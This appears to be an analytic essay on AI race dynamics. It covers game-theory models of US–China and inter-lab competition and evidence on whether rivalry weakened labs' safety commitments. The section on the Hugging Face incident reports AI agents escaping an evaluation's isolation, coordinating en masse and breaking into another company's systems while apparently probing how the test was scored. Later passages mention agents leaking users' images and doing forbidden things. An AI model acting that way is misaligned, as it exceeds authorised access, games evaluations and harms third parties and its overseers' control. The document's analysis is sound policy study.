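Many later papers start from the model in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

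A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 (whoever causes it), and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is *enmity*. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can win only by dropping its own safety just below *s* − *D*. It would then succeed with a probability of about *s* − *D*. If it lets the leader win instead, it gets 1 − *e* with probability *s*. The laggard is indifferent when

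s − D = s(1 − e), which gives s = D/e

The leader can stay ahead only if its safety is at most *D*/*e*, capped at 1. If it is any more careful, the laggard will cut its own precautions and overtake. This limit matches the paper's result for known capabilities. With *D* = 0.2 and *e* = 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. With *e* = 0.5, its safety rises to 0.4 and the risk falls to 60%. Once *e* is 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe and still stay ahead.

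Enmity is a slightly misleading name for *e*. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, describes *e* as how a firm compares a disaster with a rival's victory. A government could have a low *e* because it gets on with its rival, or because it is terrified of a disaster. For the US government, *e* is the harm of a Chinese lead as a share of the harm of a catastrophe, and whether a slowdown is worthwhile depends on this ratio.

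Only the enmity of the side that is behind matters in the derivation, because the leader prefers to win in any case. If the United States is ahead, its safety depends on how bad Chinese leaders think an American victory would be compared with a disaster. An American plan that describes AI as a race for "global dominance" probably makes an American victory look worse to them.

### A longer lead or a less hostile rival

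Since each unit of safety means giving up a unit of capability, we can read *D* as the lead divided by the delay that total safety would cause. The table uses a lead of seven months. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, so delays of 12 and 24 months are reasonable illustrations. A delay of 35 months gives the earlier *D* of 0.2.

| Delay that total safety would cause | Risk at *e* = 1 | Risk at *e* = 0.5 | Risk at *e* = 0.25 |
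|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 24 months | 71% | 42% | 0% |
| 35 months | 80% | 60% | 20% |

The model assumes that a winner with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, so these percentages are not forecasts. In the model, doubling the lead has the same effect as halving enmity, so each side of the pause debate can find support in it. A larger lead makes a disaster less likely, as supporters of export controls say, and so does less enmity, which favours diplomacy.

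The two policies can also work against each other. If stricter controls lengthened the American lead from seven months to nine but raised China's *e* from 0.5 to 0.64, the leader could take no more safety precautions than before.

Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead permits corresponds to *e* = 1, where the leader can slow down for safety by exactly the size of its lead. At lower values of *e*, it can slow down by more than that, because the laggard could overtake only by taking a risk it considers worse than losing.

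The model overstates how much of its lead a team would use for safety. In the model, a team gains nothing from winning by a wide margin, so it always uses its whole lead to make its AI safer. A company that is seven months ahead can use some of that time to win customers instead.

### More teams and more information

For the general case, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum. The higher this maximum, the more the race depends on skill, and the less a team can gain by skimping on safety. With a maximum of 2, their formulas give these risks:

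| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 19% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% | 45% |

Adding teams to the race usually raises the risk of disaster, because the runner-up is likely to be closer to the leader. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has many rivals.

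In the model, information about capabilities can make a disaster more likely, which surprised its inventors. A team that knows it is narrowly behind also knows that a small cut in safety would put it in front. A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, can't tell whether the same cut would change the result, so it has less reason to make it. However, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own when enmity is low and skill matters little.

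The result about the number of teams applies within countries as well as between them. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find a critical number of firms above which every firm races, even though it expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and the industry puts more into speed when the same resources are split among more firms. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, though few of them could have afforded a frontier model today.

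Some of the danger therefore comes from competition among American labs and would remain if China stopped racing. Merging the labs could reduce that danger, but it would give more power to fewer people.

### Two payoff tables

Armstrong's teams choose how carefully to race, but they can't choose not to race. The usual way to study the choice of whether to race is a table of payoffs. Here are the payoffs to the United States, on an arbitrary scale where higher is better. China faces the same choice with the roles reversed.

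| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The US pauses | 3 | 0 |
| The US races | 4 | 1 |

Whatever China does, the United States gets one point more by racing. China reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 point each, although each would get 3 if both paused. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, and in a single round neither side can rely on the other's promise to pause, because each would do better by breaking it.

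Now change one number, so that racing alone is worth 2 instead of 4.

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The US pauses | 3 | 0 |
| The US races | 2 | 1 |

The best choice now depends on what the other side does. If the chance that China pauses is *p*, pausing is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so pausing is better when *p* is above 50%. In this *trust dilemma*, both sides prefer a mutual pause and neither wants to break it, but they may race anyway because each fears that the other will.

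The difference between the tables can come entirely from beliefs about AI risk. Suppose racing alone is worth 4 if the winner keeps control of its AI, and 0 if there is a disaster. With a 25% chance of disaster, racing alone is worth 3, the same as a mutual pause. With a 50% chance it is worth 2, as in the second table. If a disaster is much worse than losing the race, with a value of say −6, any risk above 10% makes a mutual pause better than racing alone. Racing can still be better than pausing if the rival races, because pausing doesn't remove the danger from the rival's AI.

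People who disagree about which table is right therefore often disagree about how dangerous AI is. The first table applies to a government that considers the warnings a hoax. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, lets readers enter their own probability of doom. For an agreement, the second table has to apply to both governments, and each has to believe that it applies to the other.

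*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a loss of control must be before pausing serves a country's own interests. It values a safe victory at 1, a loss of control at −*C* and, in a winner-takes-all race, a safe defeat at 0. It assumes that the winner causes a catastrophe 15% of the time if it raced and never if it paused. It also assumes that racing makes a country more likely to win against a rival that pauses.

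If the two countries are level and fairly sure how to build superintelligence, their formulas give two thresholds:

- Below *C* ≈ 1.6, both countries race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9, a mutual pause is stable, and so is a mutual race.
- Above 8.9, each country pauses even if the other one races.

More uncertainty about the technology and a smaller advantage to the winner both lower these thresholds. A lead, however, can make a mutual pause harder to agree on. If the leader would win 73% of races on equal terms, it will accept a mutual pause once *C* reaches about 0.4, but the laggard will accept one only at about 2.8. Both sides must accept, so *C* has to reach the higher figure. A larger American lead might therefore let the United States be more careful by itself while making China less willing to pause.

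Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as a serious harm. They cite President Biden's October 2023 executive order and the safety summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. That evidence is weaker now, since Vice President Vance treated safety concerns as an obstacle at the 2025 Paris summit.

### The security dilemma

A *security dilemma* arises when one country's efforts to protect itself make its rival less safe. The rival responds in kind, and both can end up worse off even if neither wanted a fight. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) apply this reasoning to superintelligence. They assume for the sake of argument, as supporters of a race believe, that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments know this.

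To be decisive, that advantage would have to defeat the other side's nuclear deterrent. China would then have reason to stop an American project before it succeeded, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres. Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid this danger in only three ways. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing. The United States might hide the project, which is hard when it needs huge data centres. Or China might expect to win, which requires a race so close that neither side has time for safety.

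Better security doesn't fully solve the problem. It could stop Chinese spies from stealing American research and erasing the lead, but an attack would then become more tempting. Secrecy also makes public debate about the risks harder, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out.

If AI could give one country a decisive advantage, a loss of control would be more worrying too. An AI that could overpower a superpower's armed forces would be at least as dangerous to the country that built it if it stopped obeying. And one country is most likely to gain such an advantage if capabilities jump very quickly, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the AI.

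Katzke and Futerman conclude that superintelligence is a trust dilemma. In their example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and the other country gets 0. With these payoffs, a country does better by holding back if the other is more than 11% likely to do the same. They infer that a treaty could work even if its checks were quite imperfect.

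The 11% comes from illustrative payoffs, and another of the paper's examples is much less encouraging. In this example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% confident that China wouldn't build one. Both governments could see racing as extremely dangerous and still race if neither could get that much reassurance.

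This critique of racing is strongest against people who believe that one country could win for good. People who expect AI to spread gradually have less reason to fear a preemptive strike, but they also have less reason to race.

### Is a close rival more dangerous than a distant one?

In Armstrong's two-team race with known capabilities, a larger gap between the teams makes everyone safer. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a larger gap doesn't always make a race safer. In their model, two states gain technical knowledge at unpredictable times and decide in each period whether to deploy a technology or wait until they understand it better. A state that deploys can choose the most powerful version it can build or a weaker one that is less likely to cause a disaster.

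If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard avoids the risky technology, and the danger rises if it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it cuts corners because it has no other way to win, and the danger falls if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this to the end of a running race. Runners who are level have little reason to risk being caught cheating, and those far behind give up, but a runner slightly behind the leaders can win only by taking a shortcut.

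China could be in that runner's position if it is about half a year behind and its leaders would find an American victory intolerable. A US slowdown that let China catch up would then give China one less reason to take risks, but the United States would lose the time its lead gives it. If hostility is only moderate, the same slowdown would make the race more dangerous. We can't tell which prediction is right without knowing how Chinese leaders see the stakes.

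Experimental evidence gives some support to the idea of a reckless laggard. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race in which they could choose safe or unsafe development. Players who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and players also responded to their opponent's previous choice. Governments have advisers and more time to think, so the experiment can't show what they would do. It does show that people can behave as Stafford and colleagues predict without having solved the equations.

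Safety research can also backfire in the model. Making a technology safer can encourage a state to deploy a more powerful version, much as better brakes might encourage someone to drive faster. Further improvements always reduce the danger once safety passes a certain level, whereas greater enmity between states never reduces it.

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) suggest a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the stakes are high, the bargain works only if the gap between leader and laggard falls within a certain range. It would also be hard to persuade Washington to accept it, as US policy is moving towards sharing less with China.

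### What changes when rivals can respond to each other?

Real developers make these choices repeatedly. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the contest between the United States and China as a series of strategic interactions. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two rivals choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race) and change it at any moment. The rivals are firms, although Fudenberg and Koh suggest in a footnote that the results might also apply to the two countries.

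Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed *g*, between 0 and 1. While AI capabilities are ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each step a firm takes forward raises its own profits at a rate *α* and lowers its rival's at a rate *β*. Pacing here means advancing at speed *g*, the same speed as safety knowledge.

In the simplest version, the disaster risk is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety. Firms that start level at the edge of safety then face three possibilities:

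- If the risk is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), permanent pacing can't last and racing is stable.
- If it is between that and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and pacing are stable.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is stable, and racing at all times is not.

Racing is faster than pacing by 1 − *g*. When both firms race, each gains only *α* − *β* per step, because its rival's advance reduces its gain by *β*. But if its rival is racing anyway, a firm gives up the full *α* for each step it doesn't take. The middle range is therefore a trust dilemma, in which firms may race only because they expect each other to.

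With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research sped up to *g* = 0.9, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and pacing would be stable at much lower levels of risk. In one example in the middle range, a leader that slows down alone and then starts racing again earns only about 1.5% less than one that races throughout, but that loss is enough to keep both firms racing.

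Firms race only when the risk is low or moderate, but those facing a low risk never stop racing, so the risk adds up over time. At 5% a year, the chance of a disaster within 20 years is almost two in three.

Hidden progress makes pacing harder. If a firm sees its rival's models only after they are deployed, the rival can race in secret and build a lead before the firm responds. When risk is in the middle range, pacing survives only if this delay is short enough. Pacing fails at lower risk even with a short delay, and survives at higher risk even with a long one. Amodei's proposal to put outside evaluators inside the labs would shorten the delay for companies, and Fudenberg and Koh cite embedded evaluators as an example of how to shorten it.

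The apparent conflict with Armstrong's finding that information is dangerous comes from differences between the models. Armstrong's teams learn only how capable their rivals are, and they choose their level of safety once. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see a rival speed up and respond, which discourages the rival from speeding up. A government that wanted less racing would therefore gain more from knowing whether the other side was still training than from measuring the lead more exactly.

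In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh show that two rival firms can keep racing until disaster strikes if they see each other's decisions very poorly, because neither expects the other to notice and copy a stop in time. Clearer information rules out racing forever, but each firm then wants the other to stop first.

### Do these models describe the real race?

States aren't single actors, as Roussel and colleagues acknowledge. An American president faces an election every four years and may care more about the next one than about a risk a decade away. Companies have their own interests too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates a developer's reasons for racing into impatience for profit, disregard for harm to others, and competition with rivals. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would directly address only competition with foreign rivals.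 These differing interests make a mutual pause harder to achieve than the payoff tables suggest, but they don't make racing any safer.

The most serious challenge to Armstrong's model is that safety and capability can rise together. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI arms race* suggests that developers may have to make their systems safe in some respects for them to work in the real world. For example, an agent that deletes its customer's files is both unsafe and a bad product. If all safety work were like that, skimping on it would slow a team down. But some precautions do delay a team, such as months of testing before a model is used, or a pause while researchers investigate a warning sign.

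Racing could also increase the danger even if every lab kept its safety budget intact. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish the capability a developer has reached from the capability it can handle safely. Faster development leaves researchers less time to study the systems at each level of capability, so they would probably know less when the next level arrives. This argument is weaker if much of the safety research can only be done on more advanced models, or if those models do the research much faster.

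The models also differ on who would suffer. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes in its main version that the risk falls on the careless developer alone. A rival would then have little reason to care whether that developer is careful, and might even benefit from an accident. This assumption might fit a military AI that failed on its own side's battlefield, but not a swarm of agents spreading across the internet.

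Nobody has measured the parameters. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% chance of catastrophe on surveys of AI researchers' opinions. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that both sides learn about safety at the same fixed rate, although governments could raise that rate by funding more research. Researchers can estimate the lead in months, but they can't convert it into *D* without knowing how long total safety would take.

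These numbers can change the policy advice as well as the size of the risk. Armstrong assumes that a winner with no precautions always causes a disaster. Suppose instead that it does so 15% of the time, and that precautions reduce this chance in proportion. With *D* = 0.2, the leader can still keep its safety at 0.2 without being overtaken, because the laggard's safety can't drop below zero. The risk is then 12%. But halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 no longer reduces the risk, because a laggard that fears disaster so little would overtake a more careful leader at either level of enmity. Reducing hostility helps much more if both governments believe that careless AI is very likely to end badly.

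## Has competition weakened precautions in practice?

Competition has weakened AI companies' safety promises, but there is much less evidence that it has weakened the precautions they actually take. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause and gave the behaviour of other developers as its main reason. OpenAI and Google have also reserved the right to adjust their precautions if rivals are less careful. But later in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic slowed their training without waiting for anyone else.

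### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, voluntary rules that required stricter safeguards for more capable models. The original policy, quoted by PC Gamer, committed Anthropic to pause training temporarily "if our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply" with its own safety procedures. This commitment did not depend on what competitors did.

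Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed the company's unilateral commitment to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It argues that if one company stopped to add safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead".

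Anthropic now promises to delay a very capable model in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then hold back until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk. It will then hold back until its own precautions are at least as good.

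Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, the situation in which Armstrong's model predicts the least safety. Both promises also apply only to models far more capable than those of early 2026. Anthropic defined these more capable models as able to compress two years of AI progress into one.

This is direct evidence, because a company loosened a commitment and named competition as the reason. But Anthropic also writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", and repeats this in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026). It gave up a promise about the future because it expected rivals to be careless, and said it would maintain or improve its existing protections.

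In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) also gives reasons besides competition. It says its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. It also blames an "anti-regulatory political climate" and says no company could build some of the safeguards alone. RAND had described the highest of its security levels for AI models as "currently not possible".

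The last reason is also connected to competition, because a company without rivals could wait until it was able to meet a security standard that is currently impossible.

### The clauses at OpenAI and Google

In April 2025, OpenAI added its own clause, under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause.

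In early 2025, Google DeepMind argued that some safeguards do much less good unless all the relevant developers adopt them, and said its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same.

GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists Meta, Microsoft and Amazon as well, bringing to six the number of American companies that consider rivals' models when they judge risk. This is sensible in one respect, because a company prevents little harm by refusing to help with a cyberattack if anyone can already download a model that will. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful developer can lower the standard for all of them. OpenAI's conditions limit how far it could lower its own standard in response, although a promise to be more protective than a rival means less when the rival has almost no protections.

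To apply the clauses properly, the companies would also need to know how capable a rival's model is and how well its safeguards work, and GovAI points out that they may lack that information.

A clause that gives a company permission isn't evidence that the company has used it. OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment, which at least gives outsiders something to check. Google has tightened part of its policy. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes an April 2026 update that raised Google's security requirements to cover insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The same commentary criticizes Google for still relying on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

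### American rivals or Chinese ones?

In these clauses, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google refer to "competitors", "another frontier AI developer" and organisations across the field, but don't name a country. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. An American law could remove much of that difficulty, because each leading American lab's closest competitors are the other American labs.

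It wouldn't remove all of it. A Chinese lab about six months behind might well count as a competitor that will "soon" have a very capable model. Anthropic's second promise would then apply only if Anthropic had strong evidence that the Chinese lab had contained the risk. OpenAI's clause would also cover a dangerous model released in Beijing.

Rivalry with China comes up more directly in discussions of stopping AI development altogether. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real", and proposes legislation to govern the pace of American labs and export controls to hold back China.

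A slowdown that bound every American lab would therefore relieve most of the pressure the companies describe in their safety policies, but it would not address Amodei's objection to a pause.

### Did haste cause the Hugging Face attack?

In the most serious incident of 2026, AI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face over three days in July. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, that its agents were probably responsible.

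METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. That explains what the agents were doing, but not why OpenAI's containment failed or why the company took a week to notice. A lab might monitor its agents too little because it was in a hurry, or because it hadn't expected them to organise themselves. To blame competition, we would need evidence that OpenAI knew about a precaution and skipped it to save time, and METR's explanation doesn't provide any.

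Other labs had similar problems. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all disclosed cases since July in which models under test did things their developers hadn't planned or had forbidden. This could mean that racing makes labs careless, or that such agents are hard to contain however careful the lab is. Comparing the four companies can't show which explanation is right, because all of them are in the race.

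### What did the pauses cost?

OpenAI responded to the July attack by pausing frontier training and moving resources into safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The pause in training models for deployment lasted two weeks, and OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

In September Sam Altman discussed a coordinated voluntary pause with rival labs at a staff meeting, although agreement might be difficult (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Later that month OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models on its own. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* links OpenAI's pause to further security breaches, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot service and caused users' images to leak. At the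 start of December it was still unclear whether the pause had ended.

Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI also scrapped the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after its researchers raised safety concerns. That decision is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition always overrides safety concerns.

Anthropic followed on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It was also delaying pre-training of new frontier models, the first stage of building them, by six weeks. Tahiti Infos reports that Anthropic will review the delay in January and extend it if the company isn't satisfied with its progress. Anthropic moved dozens of employees to safety work and plans to add more than 100 others.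 Amodei says no incident prompted the delay.

Anthropic therefore held back, although nine months earlier it had dropped its pledge to do so. It had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. Under the old pledge, outsiders would have known in advance when to expect a pause, and nobody can hold the company to the new arrangement in the same way.

Neither company has shown how much progress it lost. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, describes the September pause as coming "at a real competitive cost" without giving a figure. Altman and Brockman were arguing for shared standards, so they had a reason to stress the loss. The loss may also have been smaller than it sounds, because chips that aren't training a model may be able to serve customers. OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers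 to its $200 plan in September because it was short of compute.

Nobody appears to have measured the effect on the American lead, and an effect this small would be hard to detect. At the rate used earlier for OpenAI's models, two weeks of progress adds about half a point on Epoch's capabilities index, and six weeks adds about 1.7 points. The uncertainty in Kimi K3's score alone is larger than that. Even if every American lab had stopped for six weeks while China kept its pace, a seven-month lead would have shrunk by only about a fifth.

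An older example suggests that the cost to a single company can be larger. Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had held back its first Claude model for roughly six months, just before ChatGPT appeared, because it wasn't sure the model was safe and didn't want to start a race. He thought the decision had "real commercial consequences", according to the transcript. The race began anyway when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The delay may have cost Anthropic a good deal, but it didn't set the United States back, because OpenAI is also American.

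### The China argument in American regulatory fights

Opponents of regulation have used the China argument for years, with mixed results. One of the clearest cases was SB 1047, the California safety-testing bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. His main stated objection was that the bill singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how risky their use was, so the veto is weak evidence that the China argument persuaded him.

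In 2025 members of Congress tried to block state regulation of AI without replacing it with federal rules. One of their arguments was that a patchwork of state laws would hold American companies back against China. Amodei says in his second essay that he publicly opposed the proposal. The Senate rejected it 99 to 1 that July. California and New York have since enacted laws that require frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

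The argument can also support stricter rules. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a Senate committee on 2 December, called access to advanced chips the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. He criticised the Biden administration for acting too slowly. Lawmakers who accept his argument would regulate chip sales more tightly and have no reason to regulate safety testing less.

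In September 2026, President Trump used the China argument against Amodei's first essay, but about two weeks later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology companies. Amodei notes that the accord encourages embedded evaluators, one of the steps he had proposed. The accord is voluntary, so Trump accepted some precautions without accepting a law.

Amodei calls for that law in his second essay. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei again argues that the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions, and he wants states to remain free to go further than any federal bill. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that OpenAI's proposal, published hours after the essay, leaves open how anyone would enforce its limits.

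Rivalry with China may have weakened precautions indirectly through these fights. Anthropic observed in February that federal policy had shifted towards "AI competitiveness" and that safety had made little progress in Washington. It was less willing to bind itself without a law that also bound its competitors. If fear of China helped to prevent such a law, it also contributed to Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge, even though Anthropic doesn't mention China in explaining that decision. The link is plausible, but many people oppose regulation for reasons unrelated to China.

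### What do Chinese labs publish?

Chinese labs publish much less about safety than American ones. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Zhipu, promised to publish policies on severe risks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have published such policies, none of them Chinese.

Anthropic's figure of three of 13 Chinese labs instead counts those that published test results. It predates Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, so it shouldn't be quoted as current. The two counts can't be combined, because a lab can publish test results without publishing a policy, or the reverse.

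Neither count measures the testing Chinese labs do in private. A lab that publishes nothing might have submitted results to Chinese regulators, or it might have done no tests at all. Competition is only one possible reason for the difference. Chinese start-ups have less money and fewer chips than their American competitors, and American labs face state laws and European rules that require them to publish safety frameworks.

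The silence still affects American policy, because a lab that publishes nothing gives American politicians no reason to think that a Chinese lab would be careful if it took the lead. Such a lab also provides Anthropic with no evidence for its second promise.

### Would the labs be more careful without rivals?

Competition has also spread precautions. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own. Amodei says he has asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies became more interested in the practice almost every time. This is his own account of his company's influence, but the other companies did adopt similar frameworks.

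Anthropic promised embedded evaluators employee-like access, and OpenAI soon made the same promise. According to thezvi, however, the labs haven't given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. If he is right, competition helped to spread a precaution and then weakened it. But labs also have to guard their secrets against foreign spies, so commercial rivalry may be only part of the reason.

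Anthropic has continued its safety work since dropping the pledge. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, almost three months ahead of schedule. Anthropic set that goal and graded the result itself, and we can't know whether it would have set a more ambitious goal under the old policy.

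It is hard to prove that competition has weakened precautions, because every frontier lab has competitors and there is no similar lab without them for comparison. Company documents show only the motives that companies are willing to state, which can be self-serving. A company might blame its rivals to justify dropping a burdensome promise, or stress how hard it is to be careful alone because it wants a law to restrain them.

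Even so, Anthropic's explanation deserves some weight, because abandoning a commitment that had helped define the company was embarrassing, and its reasoning matches what formal models of racing predict. The explanation is good evidence that competition made one company less willing to promise a pause, but there is much weaker evidence that competition made any particular system less safe.

A law that bound all American labs would offer a partial test. If those labs became much more careful while Chinese labs carried on as before, that would suggest that competition among American labs had weakened precautions more than competition with China had.

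## Would China slow down too, and could each side check the other?

The Chinese government has not said publicly whether it would slow AI development if the United States did the same. Prominent Chinese experts oppose a general slowdown, though some would restrict certain kinds of dangerous systems. If inspectors could enter data centres, each country could probably detect a very large training run by the other. But neither could yet confirm that the other had stopped improving its models.

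### Is China racing to the frontier?

Chinese state plans put more weight on using AI than on building the most powerful model. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan, which aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The plan covers science, industry, consumer goods and public services, and sets no date for reaching AGI. At a Politburo meeting that April, Xi had called for AI development to be strongly oriented towards applications.

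Official boasts follow the same pattern. In an article on Xi's July 2026 speech in Shanghai, Li supports the claim that China is a global leader in AI by citing an industry worth 1.2 trillion yuan (about $177 billion), more than 6,200 AI companies and 10 billion downloads of open models. These figures don't measure how capable China's best model is.

Chinese companies are more ambitious. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has said his company's goal is AGI. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a step towards superintelligence. Such talk attracts investors and engineers, as it does in California, but Alibaba had also promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years.

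The chip shortage makes China's aims hard to read, because a country without enough chips to race would concentrate on applications whether or not it wanted to race. China's behaviour when it can buy chips is more informative. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* quotes Treasury Secretary Bessent on a "paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200, the best chip Chinese buyers can get under an American export licence. A government determined to reach superintelligence first would presumably want every chip it could buy. Bessent thinks China is trying to build its own chip industry, which he considers many years behind. That strategy would suit a long contest better than a short one. But Chinese companies also smuggle chips and rent them abroad, so the weak orders may reflect pressure from Beijing more than a lack of demand from the labs.

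China's binding rules also leave unclear whether it would slow down. The 2023 measures that require AI services to uphold socialist values apply to services offered to the public and exempt in-house research and development. A revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, provides for closer monitoring of AI risks but sets no limit on training. Beijing has shown that it can make companies register their models, and it could presumably make them report training runs too. So far it has not used that power to slow frontier AI development.

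The evidence therefore fits the view that China's government mainly wants AI to be widely adopted, while a handful of labs want to reach the frontier. If that is right, Beijing would lose fairly little from a freeze on frontier training, since Chinese companies could go on putting existing models into factories and phones. The United States would give up progress in the part of AI where it leads. Beijing might then accept a deal more readily than Washington, although Chinese priorities could change quickly if leaders came to believe that superintelligence was close.

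### How did China respond to the slowdown debate?

China's Foreign Ministry responded on 14 September, two days after Amodei published his essay, but neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global AI governance, and called for open and inclusive development.

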